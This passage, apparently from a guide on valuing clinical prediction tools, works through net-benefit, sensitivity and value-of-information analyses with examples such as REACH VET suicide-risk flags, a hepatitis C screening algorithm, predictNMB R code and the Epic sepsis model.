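The patients in Simon and colleagues' trial had at least told someone about their suicidal thoughts, whereas a model can flag people who have not. REACH VET is the best-studied programme that acts on a model's flags. When a patient enters the top 0.1% of predicted risk, a clinician reviews their care and contacts them, and may offer a safety plan or closer monitoring. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) studied 173,313 veterans from before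 and after the programme began.

People tend to enter the top tier after a crisis and then improve, so comparing them before and after the flag would have been misleading. Before the programme existed, the share of top-tier patients with a documented suicide attempt was already 7 percentage points lower in the six months after they entered the tier than in the six months before. McCarthy and colleagues therefore compared the fall under the programme with the fall in earlier years and with the change among patients just below the cut-off. They attributed a further reduction of 5 percentage points to the programme after adjusting for age and sex, or 2 points without the adjustment. This is encouraging, but the veterans were not randomised, and the estimated effect depends on the statistical model.

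Deaths did not fall measurably. In *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025) used the same kind of comparison and estimated hazard ratios for suicide of 1.25 over 12 months (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.67) and 0.92 over 24 months (0.68 to 1.24). The 24-month interval ranges from a 32% reduction in the hazard to a 24% increase. Dent and colleagues calculate that detecting a 10% difference over 12 months would take about 1.4 million patients.

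REACH VET's flags were again precise enough by the simulation's standard. Before the programme began, 0.25% of top-tier patients died by suicide within six months, which already exceeds the 0.15% a year required for CBT. The 0.05% quoted earlier is much lower only because it covers a shorter period. If the programme does not prevent deaths, the most likely explanations are that the extra care is too weak or that it comes on top of care these patients already receive.

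The first randomised trial of alerts from a suicide-risk model measured how often doctors decided to assess a patient's risk. Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, randomised 596 visits to neurology clinics in Tennessee by patients with a predicted 30-day risk of at least 2%. Doctors chose an assessment in 42% of visits with a pop-up alert, compared with 4% when the warning was only an icon in the patient's record. The researchers found no suicide attempts in either group in the following 30 days, so the trial could not show whether assessment prevents them.

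The average predicted risk was a little over 3%, which implies about 19 attempts among the 561 patients, but none were recorded. Some patients may have gone to other hospitals after an attempt, but a shortfall this large suggests that the model greatly overestimated risk in these clinics. The team had already tested the model in the same medical centre, but that test wasn't limited to neurology patients, whose base rate could be much lower.

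There is still little evidence on treatment for people flagged by a model. *Understanding the time period preceding psychiatric hospitalization* (2026) reports that researchers have yet to establish what such people need or would accept. Even for patients treated in hospital for self-harm, who are easier to identify, the margin for cost-effectiveness is small. An Australian analysis, *Modelling the cost-effectiveness of brief aftercare interventions following hospital-treated self-harm* (2023), found that aftercare for these patients would stop being cost-effective if its effect were about 28% smaller.

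A larger trial, which randomises behavioural health clinics to start using a suicide-risk model in one of three waves, could provide a more direct answer. Its registration, reproduced by Syfrah (2023), lists January 2026 as the completion date, and Veeva's *Implementation of Suicide Risk Models in Health Systems* gives a planned size of 394,000 adults. Because the trial compares clinics that use the model with clinics that provide their usual suicide prevention, it tests the flags and the care that follows them together. Patients of these clinics probably have a higher base rate than primary-care patients, so a good result would not settle whether the model is worth using in primary care.

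## Finding the inputs that decide the result

In the suicide-prevention example, the result depended more on whether phone calls work than on how accurate the model is. Sensitivity analysis is the general method for finding which inputs matter most. An analyst changes the inputs, recalculates the net benefit, and sees which changes would reverse the decision.

### One input at a time

The simplest test changes one input and holds the others fixed.

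| Input | Illustrative value | Change in net benefit if the input rises by 1% | Value at which net benefit is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment effect (*e*) | 0.30 | +2.0% | 0.15 |
| Loss per case | $20,000 | +2.0% | $10,000 |
| Benefit per detected case (*b*) | $5,000 | +1.67% | $2,000 |
| Recall | 60% | +1.0% | 0% |
| Precision | 20% | +0.83% | 9.1% |
| Cost per false alarm (*c*) | $500 | −0.67% | $1,250 |
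| Cost of acting on a real case | $1,000 | −0.33% | $4,000 |

The figures for recall and precision follow from writing net benefit, before fixed costs, as

net benefit = *N* × π × recall × (*b* + *c* − *c* / precision)

Recall multiplies everything else, so a 1% rise in recall raises net benefit by exactly 1%. Precision appears only in the last term. In the illustrative example, the bracket is $5,500 − $2,500 = $3,000. If precision rises by 1%, from 20% to 20.2%, the $2,500 falls by about $25, which adds 0.83% to the $3,000. In general, the percentage change in net benefit for a 1% rise in precision is

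break-even precision / (precision − break-even precision)

This is greater than 1 only when precision is below twice the break-even precision, or 18.2% in the example. Below that level, a proportional gain in precision is worth more than the same proportional gain in recall, and above it the gain in recall is worth more. At a precision of 10%, a 1% proportional gain in precision raises net benefit by about 10%, while at a precision of 40% it adds only 0.3%. Fixed costs increase these percentage gains in net benefit but do not affect the rule, because they multiply the gains from recall and precision by the same factor.

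The rule is about proportional gains. When precision is lower than recall, adding one percentage point to precision is a bigger proportional gain than adding one to recall. In the example, an extra point of recall is worth $6,000 and an extra point of precision about $14,000.

The treatment effect has twice as much influence as recall because the gross benefit it produces, $720,000 (120 × 0.30 × $20,000), is twice the net benefit. Adding up the figures for the loss per case, the cost of acting and the cost per false alarm is a quick way to check them. They should total 1 because doubling every price doubles the net benefit, and they do here (2.0 − 0.33 − 0.67).

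A 1% relative increase in the base rate raises net benefit by 1% if recall and precision stay fixed. If recall and specificity stay fixed, as in the earlier base-rate table, net benefit rises by 1.7% because precision rises too.

All these percentages apply only to small changes. For example, halving precision removes 83% of the net benefit, as shown earlier, whereas extrapolating from the 0.83 would give a loss of about 42%.

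An input with a large percentage can still be unimportant if its value is well known. Suppose a large test puts the illustrative tool's recall between 55% and 65%. Net benefit then lies between $330,000 and $390,000, a range too narrow to change anyone's mind about the tool. If the only evidence on the treatment is a small trial compatible with values from 0.10 to 0.45, net benefit could be anywhere from −$120,000 to $720,000. It would make sense to spend the next research dollar on studying the treatment, even if the model's developers control the budget.

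### Why recall and precision move together

A one-way test that varies recall or precision alone represents a different model, or the same model in a different population. It does not show the effect of moving the cut-off, which changes both.

Analysts sometimes combine the best values of each input into an optimistic scenario and the worst into a pessimistic one, which can produce combinations that the tool can't achieve. The three illustrative cut-offs discussed earlier have recalls of 35% to 75% and precisions of 12.5% to 35%, but the highest precision comes with the lowest recall. Net benefit at these cut-offs ranges from $225,000 to $360,000. Combining the highest recall with the highest precision would give about $611,000, and combining the lowest of each would give $105,000.

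Improving recall and precision at once takes a better model. Suppose the scores of cases and non-cases follow two bell curves of equal width, and the cut-off is at the 9.1% threshold probability. An AUC of 0.91 then gives a recall of 54%, a precision of 23% and a net benefit of about $362,000, close to the illustrative tool's. Raising the AUC to 0.95 would raise recall to 68%, precision to 30% and net benefit to about $525,000. The better model is therefore worth at most $163,000 more in this population.

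### Testing for hepatitis C

*Potential Cost-Effectiveness of Machine Learning-Enabled Primary Care Identification of Hepatitis C Virus* (Martin, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of cut-off can matter. It estimates the value of a model for finding undiagnosed hepatitis C, a viral infection that slowly damages the liver. Drugs cure more than 95% of patients, but many people do not know they are infected. The model's developers trained it on the records of 16 million American patients from 2015 to 2020. It flagged infected people an average of 6.5 months before ordinary testing found them.

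Martin and colleagues simulated a million primary-care patients, 200 of whom would be diagnosed within a year anyway. Everyone the algorithm flagged had a $14 antibody test, and those who tested positive had further tests and a $25,000 course of drugs. The simulation followed patients' liver disease for life, counted only the costs to whoever pays for their care, and discounted costs and health at 3% a year. The main analysis treated the algorithm as free.

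The last column below converts the results into net benefit, valuing a QALY at $100,000, the study's limit for cost-effectiveness.

| Recall | Precision | Flags per million patients | Cost per QALY gained | Net benefit per million patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.02% | 500 | Saves money | $200,000 |
| 10% | 1.12% | 1,800 | $15,298 | $220,000 |
| 15% | 0.66% | 4,500 | $56,079 | $235,000 |
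| 20% | 0.47% | 8,500 | $73,078 | $210,000 |
| 25% | 0.36% | 13,900 | $84,821 | $155,000 |
| 30% | 0.27% | 22,200 | $94,022 | $75,000 |
| 35% | 0.21% | 33,300 | $102,280 | −$35,000 |

The algorithm was potentially cost-saving at the lowest recall levels and cost-effective up to a recall of 30%, which Martin and colleagues call optimal. They chose the highest recall at which the average cost per QALY stayed below $100,000. But going from 25% to 30% recall costs about $330,000 and gains 2.5 QALYs, or roughly $132,000 per additional QALY, so that step is not worth taking by the study's own standard. Net benefit is highest at a recall of about 10% to 15%, and at 30% it is only a third as large.

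Finding more cases lowers the net benefit here because each extra case takes too many flags to find. An extra case brings about 0.25 QALYs, worth $25,000, but the published totals imply that it also adds about $21,000 in costs other than the $14 tests. That leaves $4,000 for testing, enough for nearly 300 flags. Finding one more case takes about 400 flags between 15% and 20% recall, and more than 800 between 25% and 30%.

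The $21,000 is surprisingly high. Bringing a $25,000 treatment forward by 6.5 months should add only about $400 at a 3% discount rate. The simulation probably includes many treatments that would not have happened without the flag, so its results may depend on more than earlier diagnosis.

The study's one-way tests show which assumptions matter at 30% recall. The cost per QALY stayed below $100,000 when the cure rate fell to 90% or when only 80% of flagged patients took the test. It rose to $118,010 with a 25-year time horizon and to $143,440 with a 6% discount rate. If the algorithm found patients five months early instead of 6.5, the cost per QALY was $136,005, and only recall levels of 20% or lower were cost-effective. The 6.5-month lead is probably optimistic now, because most of the training data came from before 2020, when American guidelines began to recommend testing all adults, and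 because a flagged patient may also wait for the test and the treatment.

Martin and colleagues also found that 30% recall remained cost-effective if the algorithm cost no more than $3 per person flagged. They conclude that modest implementation costs are unlikely to change the result. But with 22,200 people flagged per million patients, that limit leaves only about $67,000 for software, maintenance and training. At 15% recall, the limit would be about $50 per person flagged, or $235,000 in total. A health system that expects to pay a realistic price for the algorithm therefore has another reason to choose the stricter cut-off of 15% recall.

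### Two inputs at a time

A tool can pass every one-way test and still lose money if two inputs are slightly worse than expected. This table varies the treatment effect and the cost per false alarm in the illustrative example.

| Treatment effect | *c* = $250 | *c* = $500 | *c* = $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | $0 | −$120,000 | −$360,000 |
| 0.20 | $240,000 | $120,000 | −$120,000 |
| 0.30 | $480,000 | $360,000 | $120,000 |
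| 0.40 | $720,000 | $600,000 | $360,000 |

If *e* falls to 0.20 or *c* doubles to $1,000, the tool still gains $120,000, but if both happen, it loses $120,000. To break even, *e* has to be at least 0.05 + *c* / $5,000, so every extra $500 per false alarm requires another ten percentage points of treatment effect. A manager may find this break-even line easier to use than the table, because she only has to judge which side of it her organisation is on.

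The table assumes that the organisation flags 600 people in every case, but a stricter cut-off can turn some of the losses into gains. With *e* at 0.20 and *c* at $1,000, flagging only the top 200 would gain 70 × $3,000 − 130 × $1,000 = $80,000.

### All inputs at once

A two-way table gives every cell the same prominence, even if some combinations are very unlikely. Probabilistic sensitivity analysis accounts for how likely each combination is by giving each uncertain input a probability distribution. As *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) describes it, the analyst draws a complete set of inputs from the distributions, calculates the net benefit of every strategy, and repeats this many times. The probability that the current choice is wrong is the share of draws in which another strategy has a higher net benefit.

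Suppose *e* has a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and *c* has a mean of $500 and a standard deviation of $200. If both are roughly normal and independent, the illustrative net benefit has a mean of $360,000 and a standard deviation of about $258,000. The tool loses money in about 8% of draws.

The inputs may not be independent. More thorough follow-up might avert more losses but also cost more for each false alarm. With a correlation of 0.5 between *e* and *c*, the tool would lose money in only 4% of draws, because a high cost tends to come with a high benefit. In an understaffed clinic, follow-up might instead be both less effective and more expensive. With a correlation of −0.5, the tool would lose money in 11% of draws.

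The result also depends on which inputs get a distribution. Martin and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of inputs for their hepatitis C model and report a 95% interval of 10 to 16 QALYs per million patients at 30% recall. But they kept the 6.5-month lead fixed, even though their one-way test showed it could reverse the result, so the interval is too narrow. They also report the average cost per QALY but not the share of draws in which it was below $100,000, which would be more useful to someone deciding whether to buy the algorithm.

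### Running the analysis in predictNMB

*predictNMB* (Parsons, Blythe and Barnett, 2023), a free package for the statistical language R, can do most of this work by simulating a prediction model and the decisions based on it. The user specifies the AUC, the base rate and a money value for each of the four outcomes. According to the introduction to *predictNMB* from rOpenSci, the group that reviewed the package, the software draws scores for cases and non-cases from two bell curves, fits a model to them, chooses a cut-off and calculates the average net benefit per person. Because recall and precision both come from the simulated scores, they trade off as they would in practice.

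This code runs the illustrative example with the distributions above:

```r
library(predictNMB)

best_guess <- function() {
  c(TP = -15000, FP = -500, TN = 0, FN = -20000)
}

sampled <- function() {
  loss   <- 20000
  effect <- rbeta(1, 6, 14)                         # mean 0.30, SD 0.10
  alarm  <- rgamma(1, shape = 6.25, rate = 0.0125)  # mean $500, SD $200
  c(TP = -loss * (1 - effect) - 1000,
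    FP = -alarm,
    TN = 0,
    FN = -loss)
}

result <- do_nmb_sim(
  sample_size = 10000, n_sims = 1000, n_valid = 10000,
  sim_auc = 0.91, event_rate = 0.02,
  cutpoint_methods = c("none", "all", "value_optimising"),
  fx_nmb_training = best_guess,
  fx_nmb_evaluation = sampled
)

gain <- result$df_result$value_optimising - result$df_result$none
mean(gain)       # average net benefit per person
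mean(gain < 0)   # share of runs in which the tool loses money
```

All four values are zero or negative because they are costs. A missed case costs the full $20,000. A detected case costs $1,000 to act on plus, on average, 70% of the $20,000, for a total of $15,000. The $5,000 difference between a missed and a detected case is *b*. The average gain over flagging nobody should be close to the $36 per person calculated earlier.

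The software uses the fixed best guesses in the first function to choose the cut-off. The second function draws new values in each run to evaluate that cut-off. rOpenSci's *Creating NMB functions* recommends this separation because a hospital has to choose a cut-off before it knows the true costs.

The package also has a helper that writes these functions, but it applies the same treatment cost to true and false positives (*R/get_nmb_sampler.R*). These costs differ in the illustrative example, so it needs functions written by hand.

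To vary the AUC and the base rate, the user replaces `do_nmb_sim` with `screen_simulation_inputs` and supplies several values of each. The software then simulates every combination and produces a two-way table.

The code draws each uncertain quantity once per run and uses it wherever it applies. Suppose the loss per case is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of $4,000. If each run uses the same loss for detected and missed cases, *b* has a standard deviation of $1,200 and falls below its break-even value of $2,000 in fewer than 1% of runs. Drawing the two losses separately would treat detected and missed cases as if they were different illnesses. The standard deviation of *b* would rise to about $4,900, and *b* would fall below $2,000 in 27% of runs, so the tool would wrongly look very risky.

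Even a well-documented example can contain an input error. In rOpenSci's *Detailed example*, a hospital considers a model that predicts pressure injuries (bedsores). The example uses a trial with a hazard ratio of 0.58, meaning that patients who received preventive care developed injuries at 58% of the usual rate. The reduction was therefore 42%, but the code enters 0.58 as the reduction. With the correct figure, the gain from treating everyone instead of nobody falls from about 750 to 500 Australian dollars per patient.

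The error is easier to see in the probabilistic version. The trial was small, and about 10% of the draws have a hazard ratio above 1, meaning that the care causes injuries. The code treats these draws as reductions of more than 100%, so the 95% intervals for treating everyone extend above zero, which is impossible when every outcome is a cost. Checking for impossible values is an easy way to catch mistakes before anyone relies on the averages.

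### Small samples and significance tests

Recall and precision are estimates from a limited number of people. Suppose developers tested the illustrative tool on 1,000 people and found 12 true and 48 false positives. The estimated net benefit for 10,000 people is still $360,000, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about $15,000 to $705,000, even if *b* and *c* are known exactly. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 12 true positives, because the benefit of each is ten times what a false alarm costs. The number of cases in a test therefore matters much more than the number of people. Testing 10,000 people and finding 120 true positives would narrow the interval to about $250,000 to $470,000.

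A 2023 paper by Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues, also titled *Decision curve analysis*, argues that it would usually do harm to reject a tool just because its net benefit isn't significantly above that of the alternatives. In its example, a statistician has to catch a train and can take one of two buses. One gets her there on time 70% of the time and the other 67%, and the difference is far from significant (p = 0.6). She should still take the first bus, because she has to take one of them and has no reason to prefer the second.

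The medical example is a hypothetical model for deciding which men need a prostate biopsy, tested on 600 men. At a threshold of 10%, the model would avoid the equivalent of nine biopsies per 100 men, compared with biopsying everyone. The p-value is 0.058, so someone who requires statistical significance would reject the model. A study would need four or five times as many men to have a reasonable chance of a significant result. At a threshold of 7.5% it would need about 12,000 men, and at 5% even 250,000 would be too few. In the meantime, doctors would keep doing biopsies that the best available evidence suggests are unnecessary.

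Vickers and colleagues still consider uncertainty relevant. They want good evidence that a model can predict the outcome at all before anyone compares net benefits. If the confidence interval included substantial harm, they would call for more research but use the model in the meantime.

Their argument is most convincing when the decision is easy to reverse. A doctor can stop using a free online calculator as soon as a better study appears. A hospital that signs a five-year contract and retrains its staff can't get that money back, so it may do better to wait for the study, even if the tool's expected net benefit is positive. The argument also depends on the estimate being unbiased, and a significance test would not correct the optimism that comes from testing a model on the data used to build it.

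### What more research is worth

Value-of-information analysis estimates how much further research is worth, rather than testing for statistical significance. Further research is valuable only if it might change a decision, so its value is the expected loss it would prevent by avoiding wrong decisions.

Suppose the evidence on the illustrative treatment leaves an 80% chance that *e* is 0.35, which gives a net benefit of $480,000, and a 20% chance that it is 0.10, which gives a loss of $120,000. The expected net benefit is 0.8 × $480,000 − 0.2 × $120,000 = $360,000, so a clinic that has to decide now should use the tool. If the clinic could learn the true value of *e* first, it would avoid the $120,000 loss in the 20% of cases where the treatment hardly works. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.2 × $120,000 = $24,000.

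Real studies are less reliable. Suppose a pilot study would give the right answer 90% of the time, whichever value is true. After a disappointing result, there would still be a 31% chance that *e* was 0.35, and the expected net benefit would still be positive, at about $65,000. The clinic would use the tool whatever the study found, so the study would be worth nothing.

A study that was right 95% of the time would be worth about $3,600 to the clinic. There is a 23% chance that its result would be disappointing, which would lower the expected net benefit to about −$15,700. The clinic would then drop the tool and avoid that loss, so the study's value is 0.23 × $15,700. That is too little for one clinic to pay for a study, but the study would be worth $180,000 in total to 50 clinics of the same size facing the same decision. If it cost $100,000, the net gain would be $80,000.

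The same method can show which input to study. *A Unified Framework to Prioritize Population and Precision Health Research* (2026) recommends calculating the value of removing the uncertainty in each input or group of inputs, and comparing the results. With the bell-shaped distributions used earlier for *e* and *c*, learning both exactly would be worth about $9,600 per 10,000 people. Learning *e* alone would be worth $7,000, but learning *c* alone only about $2. The cost of a false alarm affects the size of the net benefit, but it would have to be almost four standard deviations above its mean to change the decision by itself.

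In *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models*, Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. They tested it on 500 American patients, 43 of whom died, and used a 2% risk threshold for giving more aggressive treatment. The model's net benefit was 0.0020 true positives per patient higher than that of treating everyone (95% confidence interval −0.0050 to 0.0055).

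To estimate how much benefit this uncertainty could lose, they resampled the 500 patients 10,000 times and treated each resample as a possible truth. The model was the best strategy in 75.9% of resamples, and treating everyone was best in the rest. In one resample, treating everyone was better by 0.0074 true positives per patient. The average loss from using the model, counting zero whenever it was the best choice, was 0.0005 true positives per patient. The United States has about 800,000 heart attacks a year, so a national guideline based on these 500 patients would lose, on average, the equivalent of 400 true positives a year, which is as harmful as 19,600 unnecessary treatments. Since researchers can often test a model on existing records, a larger study seems well worth its cost.

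The model's advantage rests on little evidence. In a later paper, *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation*, Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2024) report the counts for a sample of 500 with the same number of deaths. The model spared 147 survivors the aggressive treatment and missed two of the 43 deaths. At a threshold of 2%, one missed death counts as much as 49 unnecessary treatments, so sparing 147 survivors offsets three missed deaths. Because the model missed only two, its advantage over treating everyone is equivalent to one death in 500 patients, or 0.0020. If it had missed one more, it would have been no better than treating everyone.

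The 2024 paper puts the value of perfect information at 0.00125, two and a half times the earlier figure, probably mainly because it starts the beta distributions for recall and specificity with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure each. For recall, the imaginary failure is a missed death, which removes most of the model's advantage and makes the choice between strategies much less certain. When two reasonable starting assumptions give such different answers, an analyst should report both.

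Without such an assumption, a very small sample can make research look less valuable than it is. In the 2022 paper, the estimated value of information at a 1% threshold rose at first as the sample grew, when it should have fallen. Only 13% of the original 500 patients had a predicted risk below 1%, and none of them died. Resampling those patients can never produce a death, so the method treats the model as safer than the evidence supports.

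Sadatsafavi and colleagues also estimated how the value of a new study depends on its size. At the 2% threshold, a study of 1,000 patients would be worth about 806 true positives a year, or 80% of the 1,004 that perfect information would bring. Increasing the size beyond 4,000 patients would add little. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (Riley, 2025) proposes choosing a study's size either by this type of calculation or by requiring a high enough probability of identifying the best strategy.

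These figures are in true positives because the researchers wanted to avoid assumptions about money. To compare them with a research budget, an organisation has to multiply them by its own *b*. The figures also cover only the uncertainty from testing a limited number of patients. If the new clinic's patients are sicker than those in the sample, or if its staff record symptoms differently, the true risk of a wrong decision is higher than calculated.

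## Checking the estimate against what happens in use

A hospital can test much of its estimate before the tool affects any patients. It makes sense to start with the cheap checks, because if the tool fails one, the hospital can skip the expensive ones.

| Check | Inputs it measures | Inputs it cannot measure |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring local past data | Base rate, recall, precision, calibration | Staff response, treatment effect (*e*), whether data arrive in time |
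| Silent run | The same inputs for current patients, and the number and timing of flags | Staff response, *e* |
| Pilot | Uptake, staff time, cost of acting, most of *c* | *e*, unless the effect is very large |
| Randomised comparison | *e*, and the combined effect of the flags and the follow-up | Effects that appear after the trial ends |

Testing a model on past data can make it look better than it is if the data include information that staff recorded after they had spotted the problem. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a test on 77,000 hospitalised adults. The model appeared accurate when the researchers included predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors already suspected sepsis by then, so a fair test uses only predictions made earlier.

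In a silent run, the model scores patients in real time but nobody sees the results. *The silent trial* describes a silent run of a model that detects blocked kidneys in infants. Its AUC fell from 0.90 on past data to 0.50, which is no better than chance. The infants' ages, the mix of left and right kidneys, and the image format had all changed. After the developers dealt with these problems, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets. If the illustrative tool did no better than chance, only 12 of its 600 flags would be real cases, and it would lose $234,000.

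A pilot lets a few teams act on the flags. It shows how long follow-up takes and how many people accept it, but it is usually too small to measure *e*. A pilot with 60 flags from the illustrative tool would reach about 12 real cases and avert three or four losses, too few to distinguish from chance.

In the most informative randomised design for a tool like this one, the tool scores everyone but staff see only a random half of the flags. In the illustrative example, 20% of the people with hidden flags would suffer the loss, compared with 14% of those with visible flags. The 20% is the tool's precision, and the relative reduction from 20% to 14% is *e*, 0.30. The trial would need about 610 flagged people in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, so the tool would have to screen about 20,000 people. Randomising the whole population, including people the tool would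 never flag, would require about 43,000 people.

Hiding flags is hard to defend once staff rely on them. It also works badly if the same staff treat patients with hidden and visible flags and apply what they learn from one group to the other. Randomising whole practices or wards, as in PRISMATIC, avoids the second problem but usually requires more patients.

### Prevented cases look like false alarms

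Recall and precision are easiest to measure before anyone acts on the flags. After that, a person who avoided a loss because of the intervention looks the same in the records as one who was never at risk. The table shows what a hospital would record for the illustrative tool if it counted every flagged person who had no loss as a false alarm.

| Illustrative example | Silent run | In use, *e* = 0.30 | In use, *e* = 0.60 |
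|---|---|---|---|
| Losses among the 600 flagged | 120 | 84 | 48 |
| Apparent precision | 20% | 14% | 8% |
| Apparent recall | 60% | 51% | 38% |
| Net benefit calculated from these figures, with *b* = $5,000 | $360,000 | $162,000 | −$36,000 |
| Actual net benefit | None yet | $360,000 | $1,080,000 |

The tool looks worse as the treatment becomes more effective. In the last column, an analyst who updated precision and recall from the records would recommend scrapping a tool that gains over a million dollars.

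Ansari, Baur and Admon simulated this problem in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026). When alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, apparent recall was too low by about 40% and apparent precision by about 65%, in relative terms, although the model had not changed. The estimated risk among unflagged people stayed accurate as long as the tool influenced care only through its flags. In the illustrative example, that risk is 80 in 9,400 with or without treatment.

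Ansari and colleagues correct the other figures by adding back the prevented events, which they calculate from the treatment's effect and the change in how many people receive it. With 84 recorded losses and an *e* of 0.30, the real number of cases is 84 / 0.70 = 120, which restores the precision of 20%. But this requires a good estimate of *e*. If *e* could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.45, the same 84 losses could mean a precision of 16% to 25%. The correction is useful for checking whether the model has deteriorated, but it can't confirm the treatment effect, which it assumes.

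The opposite error, in which a harmful tool still looks accurate, is more dangerous. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves palliative radiotherapy for cancer patients with a good predicted chance of survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a poor prognosis but respond best to radiotherapy. Withholding it shortens their lives, which makes the predictions look at least as accurate as before.

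Screening tools usually direct treatment towards high-risk people. In the simple case that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, with two risk groups and a treatment that nobody received before, a fall in AUC after the tool goes into use means the treatment helped, and a rise means it did harm. The online skills training that appeared to increase self-harm would therefore have raised a suicide-risk model's AUC, making the model look better. In a real hospital, a fall in AUC could also mean that the model has deteriorated, so the AUC alone can't show whether the tool is working.

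A common research definition of sepsis counts patients as cases only if doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt both orders. Some false alarms may then enter the records as correct flags, which raises apparent precision.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic, which makes the most widely used hospital records system in the United States, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Of 38,455 hospitalisations, 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%). It found 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709, for a recall of 33% and a precision of 12%.

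The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.77 to 0.83. NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary from the US agency that supported the research, describes this AUC as the model being "63% effective" at detecting sepsis early. An analyst who entered 63% as the recall would nearly double the estimated number of cases found.

The table applies the illustrative *b* of $5,000 and *c* of $500 to the Michigan figures. The first row assumes an AUC of 0.80, two bell curves of equal width and the same number of alerts.

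| Basis of the estimate | Useful flags | Other flags | Precision | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC within Epic's reported range | 1,448 | 5,523 | 21% | $4.5 million |
| Local test | 843 | 6,128 | 12% | $1.2 million |
| Local test, counting only patients without timely antibiotics | 183 | 6,788 | 2.6% | −$2.5 million |

The local test removes about three-quarters of the estimated net benefit. The last row removes the rest, because doctors had already given timely antibiotics to 660 of the 843 patients the model found. This row is somewhat pessimistic, since an alert might have sped up treatment for some of those 660. On these figures, accounting for what doctors were already doing lowers the estimate by about $3.6 million, slightly more than the $3.3 million lost to lower accuracy.

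Part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's comes from different definitions of sepsis. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that a definition based on billing codes was imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A hospital should use the definition that matches the patients its staff would treat differently.

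These results are now mostly of historical interest. Epic released a second version of the model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. The second version was better than the first at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. At a recall of 60%, its precision was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version.

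The last two columns below follow from the published figures, again using the illustrative *b* and *c*.

| Health system | Cut-off score for 60% recall | AUC | Precision | Share flagged | Net benefit per 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% | 19% | $0.4 million |
| Oregon | 29 | 0.85 | 26% | 15% | $1.4 million |
| Emory | 37 | 0.90 | 25% | 8% | $0.7 million |
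| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% | 5% | $0.3 million |

The site with the highest AUC had the lowest net benefit per encounter because sepsis was rarest there. The cut-off scores also differed so much between sites that one hospital could not safely use another's.

The 60% recall leaves out some patients. The model can't make reliable predictions in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded people who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed lowers the recall there to about 42%.

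The precision figures are per hospital stay, but the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes. Staff who wanted to catch sepsis within the next 12 hours would have to handle 21 to 35 high scores for each correct one. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours substantially reduced the number of alerts but did not make them more accurate. A hospital therefore needs the per-alert figures if each false alert does further harm.

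Wong and colleagues collected their data while staff were responding to the new model's alerts, which could have affected which patients met the definition of sepsis. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model was introduced, which is reassuring, but effects in opposite directions could have cancelled out. They ran the old version silently for comparison. Running both silently would have given a cleaner comparison, but the hospitals depended on the alerts.

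### Whether sepsis alerts help patients

A tool's AUC does not show whether patients benefit from its use. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes a randomised study at one emergency department that gave some doctors the Epic model's alerts and silenced them for others. Pharmacists also received a notification. Among 598 patients with sepsis, the median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. The median number of days alive and out of hospital in the first 28 rose from 22.5 to 24.1.

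The second result is surprisingly large for a 42-minute difference. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites evidence that each hour of delay is associated with a 4% increase in mortality. If the delay causes the increase and about 10% of sepsis patients die, treating patients 42 minutes sooner would prevent roughly one death per 360. The comparison also doesn't measure the harm from false alarms, because all 598 patients had sepsis.

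The gain depends on how fast treatment already is. In a Thai hospital that the same review describes, alerts shortened the median time from triage to antibiotics only from 50 minutes to 46. A hospital like that should not use a value of *e* from one where patients wait three hours.

Before-and-after comparisons can suggest much larger effects. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a 2026 study of the Epic model in one health system, reports mortality of 1.21% among all inpatients after staff could see the scores, a third below the expected 1.82%. In the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied, patients with sepsis accounted for between 36% and 54% of hospital deaths. At those shares, the alerts would have had to prevent roughly 60% to 90% of deaths among patients with sepsis to reduce total deaths by a third, which is hard to believe.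 The period with visible scores ran only from late August to late December, so it left out most of the winter, and the statistical adjustment may have missed other changes.

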